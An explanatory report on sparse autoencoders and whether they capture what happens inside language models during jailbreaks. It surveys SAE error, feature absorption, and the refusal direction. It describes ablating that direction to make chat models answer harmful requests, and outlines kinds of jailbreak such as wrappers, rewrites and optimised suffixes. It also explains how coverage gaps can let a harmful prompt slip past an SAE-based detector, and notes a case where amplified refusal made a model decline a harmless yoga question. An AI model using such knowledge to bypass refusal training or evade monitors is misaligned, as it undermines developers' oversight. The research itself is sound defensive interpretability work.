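# Do sparse autoencoders capture what happens inside a language model during a jailbreak?

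## What is a sparse autoencoder, and how can it miss something?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break the internal activity of a larger network into parts a person can understand. The larger network is usually a language model, a program that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A language model's internal activity consists of long lists of numbers with no obvious meaning. An SAE represents each list as a sum of a few entries from a very large learned catalogue. Many of these entries have a meaning that can be stated, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or an error in a piece of code.

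Researchers hope to use these descriptions in safety work, including the study of jailbreaks, which are prompts built to make a model comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from their employer Anthropic, and listed which catalogue entries become active during jailbreaks as a question for future study. Google DeepMind (2025) named studying jailbreaks as one purpose of Gemma Scope 2, a free collection of SAEs for its Gemma 3 models. However, SAEs learn mostly from ordinary text, which jailbreaks seldom resemble. To judge whether the catalogue covers what happens inside the model during a jailbreak, one needs to know how an SAE works and what the usual scores for it leave out.

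### Activations, directions and superposition

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes that vector through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer as two additions:

x′ = x + Attn(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

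x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) step works on each token separately. Each step adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which the model converts into probabilities for the next token after the last layer. The residual stream is 512 numbers wide in Pythia-70M, a tiny research model, and a few thousand wide in the mid-sized models that most of this research uses. The numbers at one token and one layer are called an activation, and most SAEs relevant to jailbreaks describe activations of the residual stream.

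The usual working hypothesis is that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. An activation, which might be a list of 512 numbers, is then a weighted sum of the directions of the concepts present. An early example came from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can use these to represent more than n concepts, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls superposition.

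Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in very small networks on artificial data. One network had to store five input properties in two dimensions. When the properties were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. Because the directions overlap, the presence of one concept looks like the faint presence of several others, but this interference is tolerable as long as few concepts are present at once. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes a regime between these two extremes, in which some directions overlap and the network still leaves out some properties. A concept can therefore be absent from the model as well as from the SAE. Elhage and colleagues were cautious about how much of their work carries over to real networks, and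 that caution still applies because SAEs are built on the assumption that superposition occurs in them.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two layers. The first, the encoder, multiplies the activation x by a matrix E, adds an offset b, and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero:

f = σ(Ex + b)

The second, the decoder, turns the surviving numbers back into an approximate activation x̂:

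x̂ = Df + c

Each column of D is a direction in the model's activation space, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. A direction together with its strength on a given token (the matching entry of f) is a feature. A feature is active, or fires, when its strength is above zero. Some researchers prefer "latent" to "feature", to distinguish what the SAE has learned from the concepts that the model itself uses. They are right to be careful, because the two may not match.

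Training adjusts E, D and the offsets to make this loss small, on average, over a large number of activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The vector x − x̂ is the reconstruction error, which Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) count as "dark matter" in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. The term S(f) penalises descriptions that use many features, and λ sets how heavily. For a given training method and dictionary size, making a description sparser usually makes it less faithful, as Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) note in *Jumping Ahead*.

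This loss doesn't specify which concepts to find. People or other language models name the features afterwards by looking at the passages on which each one fires. The loss also doesn't measure the model's behaviour, so an error of a given length adds the same amount to the loss whether or not it affects the next layer.

The main variants differ in σ and S. The simplest, used by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), combines a ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero, with an L1 penalty, which is the sum of all the strengths. The L1 penalty is easy to train with, but it depends on the strength of the active features as well as their number, so it biases the strengths downwards. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI developed TopK SAEs for language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*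 (2024). These keep the k largest strengths, set the rest to zero, and need no penalty. JumpReLU SAEs, from Rajamanoharan and colleagues, learn a separate threshold for each feature. They set strengths below the threshold to zero, leave the rest unchanged, and penalise the number of active features directly. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes JumpReLU and a close relative of TopK as the state of the art, and argues that training with the wrong number of active features produces incorrect features.

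Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for the residual stream with 16,000 to a million features and training targets of 10 to 150 active features per token.

### What the usual scores measure

L0 is the number of features active on a token, usually given as an average over many tokens. It measures sparsity only.

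The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures faithfulness. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) writes it as

FVU = Var(x − x̂) / Var(x)

Rajamanoharan and colleagues define FVU slightly differently, as the average squared error divided by the squared error from always guessing the average activation. The definitions agree when the errors average to zero. All three of the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance, an FVU of at most 0.35, with fewer than 300 features active per token. Jailbreak prompts that share a long template produce similar activations, so the variance in the denominator may be small, and the same absolute error then gives a higher, and so worse, FVU.

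*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) points out that FVU doesn't measure how an error affects later layers. Splicing measures this by replacing the true activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, running the remaining layers on it, and recording how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. The two scores can disagree. In the first Gemma Scope collection, FVU was roughly the same for SAEs on the residual stream as for SAEs on the output of a single attention or MLP step, but splicing consistently harmed prediction more in the residual stream. Lieberum and colleagues suspect this is because the residual stream carries information from all earlier layers to all later ones, so a large error in one layer's contribution is only a small error in the total.

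Even a splicing score depends on its baseline. Gao and colleagues spliced a 16-million-feature SAE into GPT-4. The SAE recovered 98.2% of the model's performance on an older scale, where zero is the performance with the activation set to zero. But setting the residual stream to zero does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well on this scale. Gao and colleagues preferred to measure how much pretraining compute a model would need to predict text as well as the spliced GPT-4 did, which was 10% of what GPT-4 had used.

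These scores are averages, by default over text similar to the SAE's training data, as both Gemma Scope reports state for their own evaluations. Whether a model refuses may depend on a few tokens in a kind of prompt that rarely appears in such text, so an SAE can have a good average score and still fail badly on those tokens.

### Refusal and the ways around it

Developers train a language model to predict a huge body of text. They then fine-tune it on conversations and on judgements about which replies are better, so that it follows harmless instructions and declines harmful ones. A jailbreak is an attempt to bypass this fine-tuning.

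Arditi and colleagues looked for the trace that this training leaves in the residual stream. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the activations at the formatting tokens between the end of the request and the start of the reply, and subtracted one average from the other:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

This gives one candidate vector for every layer and token position. The refusal direction, r, is the candidate that best controlled refusal on a further, smaller set of instructions. The experiment covered 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the component along r from every activation led the models to answer harmful requests they would otherwise have declined. Adding r led them to refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the physical benefits of yoga, on the grounds that the information could be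 dangerous.

The effect was strong but uneven. When the researchers edited the model's weights to remove the refusal direction, the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that a model answers under attack) was 79.2% for Qwen 7B. For Llama-2 7B, it was 22.6% with the developer's default instructions and 79.9% without them. The refusal direction is a useful reference point for studying SAEs because it is derived from labelled prompts, independently of any dictionary, and has been shown to change behaviour. Researchers can check whether a given set of features contains it.

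Most jailbreaks work through the prompt and leave the model's weights unchanged. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into wrappers and rewrites. Wrappers place the original request inside a template, such as a role-play scenario. Rewrites paraphrase the request or recast it entirely, often with the help of another language model. An attacker can also use an optimisation program to find a string of characters, often gibberish to a human reader, that makes the model more likely to comply when placed after the request. These added strings could be counted as wrappers, but this report treats them separately.

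A wrapper leaves the wording of the request intact, so a researcher can compare the same tokens with and without the attack, as Assogba and colleagues do. This comparison isn't possible with a rewrite, because the wording changes. A rewrite may also be fluent prose of a kind common on the web, while an optimised string resembles almost nothing found there.

### A loss in two dimensions

A small example shows how a dictionary can fail even when it seems complete. The model's activations in this example have only two numbers, and the SAE has three features, with unit-length directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It is a TopK SAE with k = 1, so only one feature can be active at a time. The encoder measures how far the activation extends along each direction.

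Now the activation (4, 3) arrives. Its extent along the three directions is 4, 3 and 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8. The SAE keeps the largest and zeroes the others, and the decoder returns

x̂ = 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.88, 3.84)

The reconstruction error is (1.12, −0.84). Its squared length is 1.96, against 25 for the activation, so 7.84% of the squared length is unexplained. No other single feature does as well. Using (1, 0) would leave 36% unexplained, and (0, 1) would leave 64%. The feature used is therefore the right one by the training loss, and 7.84% would be a very good figure for a real SAE.

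But suppose a later layer computes 0.8x − 0.6y from the two numbers. On the true activation it gets 3.2 − 1.8 = 1.4. On the reconstruction it gets 2.304 − 2.304 = 0. All of the signal this layer uses was in the 7.84% that the reconstruction missed. If the layer's output decided whether the model refused or complied, replacing the activation with the reconstruction could reverse the decision, and the list of active features would not show why.

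The dictionary's features span the whole plane, so they can express the activation exactly, as 4 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1). The limit of one active feature rules that answer out. Adding a fourth feature along (0.8, −0.6), the direction the later layer depends on, would not help. Its strength would be only 1.4, so the feature with strength 4.8 would still be the active one.

The example shows that neither a low FVU nor a dictionary that spans the space rules this out. We can't tell from it how often this happens in real SAEs, which allow dozens or hundreds of active features in thousands of dimensions. Gao and colleagues raise the same concern about full-sized SAEs, which may fail to model the features that matter most for behaviour as long as their error is above zero.

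### Missing, silent and misleading features

A coverage gap is activity that affects the model's behaviour but that the active features represent wrongly or not at all. Gaps that arise in different ways require different evidence.

The dictionary may have no feature for the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough when asked, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest dictionary. A missing feature need not mean missing information. In their example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and a feature for places in New York state would together pick out New York City. A person searching the dictionary for a "New York City" feature would still come away empty-handed, and so might a monitor built on one. (Why rare concepts, and some very broad ones, tend to go missing is a subject in itself.)

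Alternatively, the feature exists but does not activate. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature in a small model that activates almost only on apostrophes, but misses many of them. Other features activate on the apostrophes in "I'll" or "don't". This is harmless specialisation, which, like splitting and absorption, leaves a feature narrower than its label. A feature can also fail to activate because its strength falls just below a JumpReLU threshold or because stronger features use up the k places, as happened to (1, 0) in the two-dimensional case. This is dangerous for a jailbreak detector that relies on a "harmful request" feature, because a harmful prompt that doesn't activate the feature looks the same to the detector as a harmless one.

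The hardest gap to notice is a feature that fires but means something else in the new setting. Go back to the activation (4, 3) and allow two active features. There are now two exact descriptions:

4 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1)

1.75 × (1, 0) + 3.75 × (0.6, 0.8)

An L1 penalty favours the second, because its strengths add up to 5.5, compared with 7 for the first. If the model produced this activation by combining the concepts behind (1, 0) and (0, 1), the SAE's list includes a strong third concept that played no part and omits one that did. The SAE would still score perfectly on both FVU and splicing, because the reconstruction error is zero and neither measure depends on which concepts were used to reconstruct the activation.

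Templeton and colleagues found a feature whose top examples in ordinary text are speakers in a dialogue and mentions of assistants. It also fires reliably in conversations with Claude, and when they forced it to a strongly negative value, the model stopped presenting itself as an AI and claimed to be a person. They took this as a hint that the feature plays a part in the model's assistant persona, a larger role than its examples in ordinary text suggest. They also warned against reading too much into features about dangerous AI that fire when a user asks Claude about itself, since the model might use such a feature to explain that it is harmless. Similarly, a "weapons" feature that fires during a jailbreak could help the model recognize the danger or prepare an answer, and we can't tell which from the label.

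### Unusual for the SAE, or for the model

A prompt is off-distribution for an SAE if it is unlike the text the SAE was trained on. The language model has its own training data, so a prompt can be off-distribution for one and not the other.

Images are the clearest case of input that a model was trained to handle but its SAE was not. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on text alone, so activations from images were "dramatically off-distribution for the SAE", though not for Claude 3 Sonnet, which accepts images as input. The features carried over anyway, and the Golden Gate Bridge feature fired on photographs of the bridge. Conversations are a more important case for jailbreaks. The same SAEs were trained on no text in Anthropic's chat format, although the model's fine-tuning relied on it. Arditi and colleagues extract the refusal direction from activations at chat-formatting tokens,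 which an SAE trained only on plain documents has not been trained to reconstruct.

Some prompts are probably unfamiliar to both the SAE and the language model. Lieberum and colleagues spliced their SAEs into Gemma 2 on several kinds of text, and the SAEs did worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. They attributed this to the SAEs' training text being mostly in English. But that text came from the same source as the pretraining data of the first Gemma models, so the Gemma models may also have been trained on less multilingual text. An optimised string of gibberish is a more extreme example, since hardly anything like it occurs in either training set.

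If the only problem is that the SAE wasn't trained on text like the prompt, training it on more suitable text may be enough. McDougall and colleagues did this when they fine-tuned the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs for chat models on two public sets of user prompts, with replies from the Gemma models themselves. If the prompt also pushes the model into an unusual state, the problem may be in the activation itself. Superposition depends on few concepts being present at once. When too many are present, as Elhage and colleagues explain, their interference adds up until several different combinations of concepts fit the same activation. They were describing toy networks, and whether any jailbreak does this to a large model would have to be tested. If one did, a bigger dictionary or more chat data would not enable an SAE to identify the correct combination.

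## What is in the activity a sparse autoencoder leaves unexplained?

Gao and colleagues measured how reconstruction error falls as dictionaries grow, using TopK SAEs on GPT-4 and on smaller models of the same design. The error fell, but towards a limit above zero. If it consisted only of concepts that the dictionary was too small to hold, a larger dictionary would shrink it towards zero, and whatever a jailbreak does inside the model would eventually get its own feature.

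### A floor under the error

For GPT-4, their fitted law gives the error from the number of features in the dictionary, n, and the number active at once, k:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k) × n^(−0.017 − 0.042 ln k) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

With 64 active features, the scaling law puts the fraction of variance left unexplained at roughly 1.79 × n^−0.192 + 0.188, where n is the number of features in the dictionary. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, while the second is a floor that doesn't depend on n. A dictionary of one million features would therefore leave about 31% of the variance unexplained, one of 16 million would leave 26%, and an infinitely large one would still leave 19%. Allowing more active features lowers the floor only slowly, to about 18% at 128.

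Gao and colleagues did not find it obvious at first that the error should have a floor, a level that remains however many features are added, but including one made their curves fit much better. They tentatively suggest that part of the activation has no sparse structure to find. Pure noise is the extreme case, since each new sample points in a new direction and extra features barely help. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports their test of this idea. With n features, the error fell as n^−0.26 on activations from GPT-2 small and as n^−0.04 on random noise with the same number of dimensions. A mixture of the two would produce a curve that drops quickly and then flattens.

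The floor comes from extending a fitted curve beyond the sizes anyone has trained, as the survey also points out, so it doesn't prove that every method must stop there. Engels and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to SAEs on Gemma 2 9B with about 60 active features, and got 0.186 + 2.708 × n^−0.317. The floor of 0.186 is almost the same as GPT-4's, but the agreement may be a coincidence, because the models, SAE designs and activation scaling all differ.

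Some of the unexplained activity may come from curvature in the activations rather than from noise. An SAE's active features on a token can only add up to points in a flat subspace, but some activations seem to lie on curved surfaces. In some models, for example, the days of the week form a circle. A flat subspace fits a curved surface imperfectly, and the fit is worse where the surface bends more. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 150 artificial datasets whose dimension and curvature could be set independently. SAEs reconstructed the flat datasets almost perfectly. On the curved ones, dimension mostly determined how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew, while curvature predicted the error left at the largest dictionary size better than dimension did.

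They then fitted scaling curves to 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Only six layers had SAEs of enough different sizes to estimate an error floor, and within each model the more curved layers had higher floors. With only six points, this evidence is no more than suggestive. Also, a dictionary can in principle follow a curve ever more closely as it grows, so curvature alone needn't produce a true floor. It could instead make the error fall too slowly for anyone to train it away, which would have much the same effect in practice.

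### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues took the error itself as their object of study. They ran 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, through Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They discarded the first 200 tokens of each passage, which SAEs find easier, and this left about 247,000 activations. For each SAE they fitted two linear regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest:

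‖x − x̂‖² ≈ a · x

x − x̂ ≈ Bx

The first predicts the size of the error from the activation x, using a single direction a. The second predicts the whole error vector, using a matrix B. Both also include a constant.

Both worked surprisingly well. The first accounted for 70% to 95% of the variance in the size of the error. The second accounted for 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE, and did worse for SAEs with larger dictionaries or more active features. The paper's summary figures are over 90% for the size and about half for the vector. The figure for the vector is an average that weights every coordinate equally, so it isn't exactly the share of the error's total variance.

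Missing features would explain why a linear rule can predict the errors of a nonlinear network. Suppose the dictionary lacks two features, the unit vectors y₁ and y₂, which are orthogonal to each other and to every feature it has learned. Whenever they are active, y₁ has strength 2 and y₂ has strength 3. A matrix B that projects x onto those two directions then gives the error vector exactly. The error's squared length equals a · x, where a = 2y₁ + 3y₂. Both are 4 when only y₁ is active, since the error is then 2y₁, and 13 when both features are active. Real features vary in strength and overlap a little, so the prediction becomes approximate. When Engels and colleagues ran the first regression on the SAE's reconstruction, which is a sum of known features, they obtained a direction close to this kind of weighted sum.

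B does more than correct for the length of Gemma Scope reconstructions, which are about 10% shorter than the true activations. If that were all it did, its predictions would have a cosine similarity with x near 1, but the similarity was about 0.5. The full activation also predicted the size of the error much better than the identity of the token, the number of active features, the length of the activation or the model's own prediction loss, except in the first few layers, where token identity did better.

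### Absent features, linear error and nonlinear error

The second regression splits an activation into three parts:

x = x̂ + Bx + remainder

Engels and colleagues call Bx the linear error and the remainder the nonlinear error. At the middle layers they studied most closely, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew more than tenfold with the number of active features held fixed, so the total error fell only because the linear error did. At other layers the nonlinear error seemed to fall somewhat, though there were few SAEs to judge by.

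They then extrapolated both trends to larger dictionaries. As the dictionary grows, the total error falls towards a floor, while the nonlinear error stays constant below that floor. The gap between the total error and its floor is error that more features would remove, which they call absent features. The gap between the floor and the nonlinear error is linear error that would remain even with a huge dictionary. This breakdown assumes that the nonlinear error stays constant as dictionaries grow.

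In their model, an activation is the sum of many sparse features and a dense part that no short list of features can express. The SAE's error has three sources: features it never learned, the dense part, and mistakes it introduces by getting the directions and strengths of its own features slightly wrong. They suspect that the linear error comes mostly from the first two and the nonlinear error mostly from the third.

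To check this, they needed activations whose true contents they knew, so they fed an SAE its own reconstructions. They added noise to the input to imitate a dense part, and noise to the output to imitate the SAE's mistakes. Their estimate of the dense part correlated at 0.98 with the input noise, and their estimate of the SAE's mistakes correlated at 0.90 with the output noise. But the method failed when they built the artificial activations from random directions, so it depends on the inputs resembling real activations.

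If they are right, a list of the features active during a jailbreak can be wrong in two ways. It can omit features, which a larger or better-trained dictionary might supply. It can also misrepresent the features it does include, because of mistakes the autoencoder introduces, and adding more features wouldn't correct those.

Three further tests examined whether the nonlinear error differs in kind from the linear error. The first repeated the regression on error size separately for each part, across 329 SAEs. The size of the nonlinear error was noticeably harder to predict than that of the linear error, as expected if the nonlinear error contained fewer unlearned features.

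For the second test, Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on the linear and nonlinear errors of an existing 16,000-feature SAE, which were about equal in size. The SAE trained on linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the one trained on nonlinear error. The features learned from linear error were also about five percentage points easier for a language model to explain. These differences are in the expected direction but small. Because an SAE could still find a good deal of structure in the nonlinear error, the results don't support a clean division into unlearned concepts and the SAE's mistakes.

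In the third test, they spliced the reconstruction and one part of the error into Gemma 2 9B, and measured how much of the model's lost performance came back. Each part restored performance roughly in proportion to its size. So the nonlinear error affects the model's behaviour, and an explanation of that behaviour can't simply leave it out.

Two attempts to reduce the nonlinear error left most of it in place. The first kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with a slower search for a better combination of the same number of features. This lowered the total FVU by 3 to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear error. The second predicted the error from SAE reconstructions at neighbouring points in the model (the previous layer's residual stream, and the attention and MLP outputs). These accounted for between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error and up to about 10% of the total.

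*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) provides some independent support for the idea that absent features make up much of the linear error. It describes SAEs for Gemma 2 trained only on medical questions and answers, and applies the same regressions to their errors. These SAEs explained 15 to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs of similar sparsity, and their remaining error was harder to predict linearly. Training on a narrow subject apparently let them learn features that a general SAE had left in its linear error.

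### Larger dictionaries fail on the same tokens

SAEs of different sizes tend to have large errors on the same tokens, which their average errors alone could not show. Engels and colleagues compared pairs of SAEs and found that multiplying the smaller one's error on every token by the same constant predicted the larger one's errors well. Accuracy declined as the difference in size grew but remained high. In a sample of 100 tokens, the linear error on individual tokens shrank as the dictionary grew, while the nonlinear error mostly stayed the same.

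Their explanation relies on the same three sources. Once a dictionary has 16,000 features, most of the error on a token comes from the dense part and the mistakes the autoencoder introduces, and neither depends much on dictionary size.

If a small SAE poorly reconstructs the few tokens on which a refusal depends, a larger one trained on the same kind of text probably will too. A researcher could use the small SAE to predict this with little compute before training the larger one. Applying this to refusals is an inference, because the tokens in the experiment came from the Pile.

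### Is the error unusually harmful?

Early in 2024 Wes Gurnee reported that replacing an activation in GPT-2 small with its SAE reconstruction changed the model's next-token probabilities much more than replacing it with a random point at the same distance from the true activation. It looked as if SAEs were systematically losing the information most important to the model's predictions.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison on about two million tokens of web text and got the same result. They then questioned the use of random points. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and very little in most others, so a random direction in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions lies mostly along directions in which activations vary little. The model may barely react to a change in such a direction.

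Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two other activations as the baseline. If activations are sums of features, this difference is also a combination of features, which makes the comparison fairer. An earlier attempt to improve the baseline moved each activation towards another one, which partly erased the original. That erasure is damaging in itself, and using two unrelated activations avoids it.

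Compared with the new baseline, the SAE errors no longer looked exceptional. At layer 6 they did nearly the same damage as the baseline, but at other layers the match varied considerably, and the reason was left open. Engels and colleagues describe the effect as having disappeared, which slightly overstates those results.

The reply removes the reason to think that SAE errors are unusually destructive, but it doesn't make them safe to ignore. They do about as much damage as a realistic change of the same size, and far more than random noise. Lee and Heimersheim also relied mainly on averages, which can hide a few decisive tokens.

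The size of an error is a poor guide to its effect, as in the two-dimensional example. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an ordinary SAE that used 593 features for the area around one high-variance direction, although scrambling that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output. An SAE trained to preserve the output used only two features there.

A 2026 experiment by Gurnee and other colleagues points in the opposite direction, showing that a small share of the variance can have most of the effect on a model's answers. They took the vector for a concept and isolated a component that typically held 6 to 7% of its variance. Swapping this component for another concept's brought the second concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest of the vector did so in 5%. The experiment didn't test whether SAEs reconstruct the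 small component.

### How a high score can hide a large error

Language models often have high-variance directions that have little to do with the content of the text. For example, on a few tokens, often including the first, some coordinates take enormous values, known as massive activations. These attract attention from other tokens largely regardless of the text's content. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows how these values inflate an SAE's score.

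They start from the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which a set of activations varies most. In the middle layers of the models they studied, PC1 accounted for 70 to 99.9% of all the variance. Call its share w. An error vector has a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it, and the squared lengths of the two add up to the squared length of the whole. The FVU is therefore a weighted average:

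FVU = w × FVU(PC1) + (1 − w) × FVU(rest)

A single direction with huge values is easy to reconstruct, and errors along PC1 made up less than 0.3% of the total error. Dropping the first term leaves

FVU(rest) ≈ FVU / (1 − w)

The SAE for GPT-2 explains 99.6% of the variance, so its FVU is 0.004. PC1 accounts for 97% of the variance, which leaves 0.03 outside it. The SAE therefore misses about 13% of the variance outside PC1 (0.004 / 0.03), or 14.1% if the inputs aren't rounded. The SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B explains 99.96% of the variance, but PC1 alone accounts for 99.89%, and the SAE misses 33% of the variance outside PC1.

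| Model | PC1's share of variance | Unexplained, total | Unexplained, outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% |

The Qwen SAE has the best usual score of the four and the Gemma SAE has by far the worst, but outside PC1, Qwen's is the worst and Gemma's is second best. Massive activations depend very little on the content of the text, so whatever distinguishes a harmful request from a harmless one probably lies mostly outside PC1, in activity that has little effect on the usual score.

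Reconstructing PC1 also uses up many of the 64 active features these SAEs allow per token. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 partly pointed along PC1. In Qwen, about 27 did even on ordinary tokens. Many combinations of features can reconstruct PC1 equally well, so each training run learns a different one. In the most affected models, 43 to 48 of the 50 features ranked most important by the damage from removing them had no counterpart in a second run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features picked at random. Someone who ranks features by importance to explain a behaviour could therefore end up studying features specific to one training run.

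As a remedy, Delisle and Tan subtract PC1 before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In Qwen, this cut the error outside PC1 by a third but still left 22% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. In the other models, the error fell by less than 5%. So massive activations conceal the error more than they cause it. Some of the remaining error may arise because the dictionaries had only four features per activation dimension and were trained on only five million tokens.

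Not every published SAE has an inflated score. For Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, the error outside PC1 was typically only 2 to 5% higher than the total error, partly because of how their developers normalise activations. Engels and colleagues used the first two collections, so their results are probably little affected. For Gemma Scope 2, the error outside PC1 was about twice the reported figure. For Qwen Scope, a collection for Qwen models, it was about 99 times the reported figure, but the gap almost disappeared when Delisle and Tan removed the most extreme 0.8% of activations.

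All of these experiments used ordinary text, such as web pages and Wikipedia articles. SAEs miss a good deal even on this familiar material, so we can't assume they capture everything during a jailbreak. The experiments didn't measure how much an SAE misses on a jailbreak prompt, where unfamiliar input may add error, or whether the missing part affects refusal. Delisle and Tan's equation would still apply to a batch of jailbreak prompts, but we would have to measure PC1's share on those prompts.

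Even the variance that an SAE explains is weak evidence that it has found the right concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of four leading SAE designs on artificial activations built from known features. Three of the designs explained around 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, and the fourth did better. Almost all of the features that the SAEs recovered were among the most frequent. The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike real concepts, so the percentages may not carry over to language models.

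## Why do broad and rare concepts go missing from a dictionary?

A rare concept can go missing because the SAE's training data contained too few examples of it. Broad concepts go missing because the sparsity penalty encourages their features not to activate on some relevant inputs, so more training doesn't fix the problem. For example, many English words start with S, but a feature that seems to represent "starts with the letter S" may not activate on some of them. Both problems could matter for jailbreaks, since "harmful request" is a broad concept and any particular way of disguising one may be rare.

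### Splitting

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes feature splitting, in which a concept that has one feature in a small dictionary is divided among several in a larger one. The paper's dictionaries ranged from 512 to about 131,000 features and were trained on a one-layer model. A small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters, while a larger one had several, including separate features for its digits and its letters.

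Splitting a concept into several features does little harm if the features are easy to find and together cover the whole concept. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a Gemma Scope SAE with two features for "starts with L", one for capital L and one for lowercase l. A classifier that used both did much better than one that used either alone. They also found a failure that is harder to notice, in which the features together miss part of the concept.

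### A feature that skips "short"

Chanin and colleagues studied first letters because the right answer is known for every word. They showed Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters, then had it give the first letter of a new word. For each letter they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects one property from labelled activations, on the activation at the new word. They then compared the probe with the SAE feature closest to it in direction. None of the Gemma Scope SAEs they tried, with 16,000 or 65,000 features, matched the probes. SAEs with few active features per token tended to have letter features that were usually right when they fired but missed many words. SAEs with many active features tended to have letter features that missed fewer words but were wrong more often when they fired.

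One SAE at layer 3 had a feature that looked like a good detector for "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines the share of its firings that are correct with the share of S-words it catches, was 0.81 out of 1. But it didn't fire on "short", although the probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. A feature for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added roughly as much "starts with S" to the activation as the main feature does when it fires.

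To check whether the model used this information, Chanin and colleagues switched off each feature in turn and measured how far the model's preference for the correct letter fell. The "short" feature had by far the largest effect. After they removed the probe's direction from this feature, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

They call this feature absorption. A broad feature stops firing in cases that a narrower feature covers, and the narrower feature carries the broad concept's direction along with its own. The broad feature's top examples don't show this gap. Absorption was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features, and it occurred in every SAE they tested, including some they trained themselves on small Qwen and Llama models. They probably undercount it, because they count a case only when the main features don't fire at all and a single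 other feature dominates. They also stop counting at layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has moved the spelling information to later tokens.

### How absorption lowers the loss

Let f₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The activation is f₁ + f₂ on "short" and f₁ on other S-words. With one feature for each concept, "short" needs two features at strength 1, so its L1 penalty is 2.

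Now tilt the direction of the "short" feature to f₂ + δf₁, and adjust the encoder so that the broad feature fires at only 1 − δ on "short". The reconstruction is still exact:

(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

The average penalty from the two features is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

where p₁₁ is the share of tokens with both concepts and p₁₀ the share with only the broad one. The penalty falls steadily as δ rises from 0 to 1. At δ = 1 the broad feature is silent on "short" and the reconstruction error is still zero, so the total loss is at its lowest.

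In this proof, the direction of the "short" feature can grow longer than 1, which isn't possible in many SAEs. If its length must be 1, the feature has to fire at √2, or about 1.41, to produce the same output. That is still less than 2, so absorption still reduces the L1 penalty, though by less. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, but absorption frees one of its k active slots for another feature.

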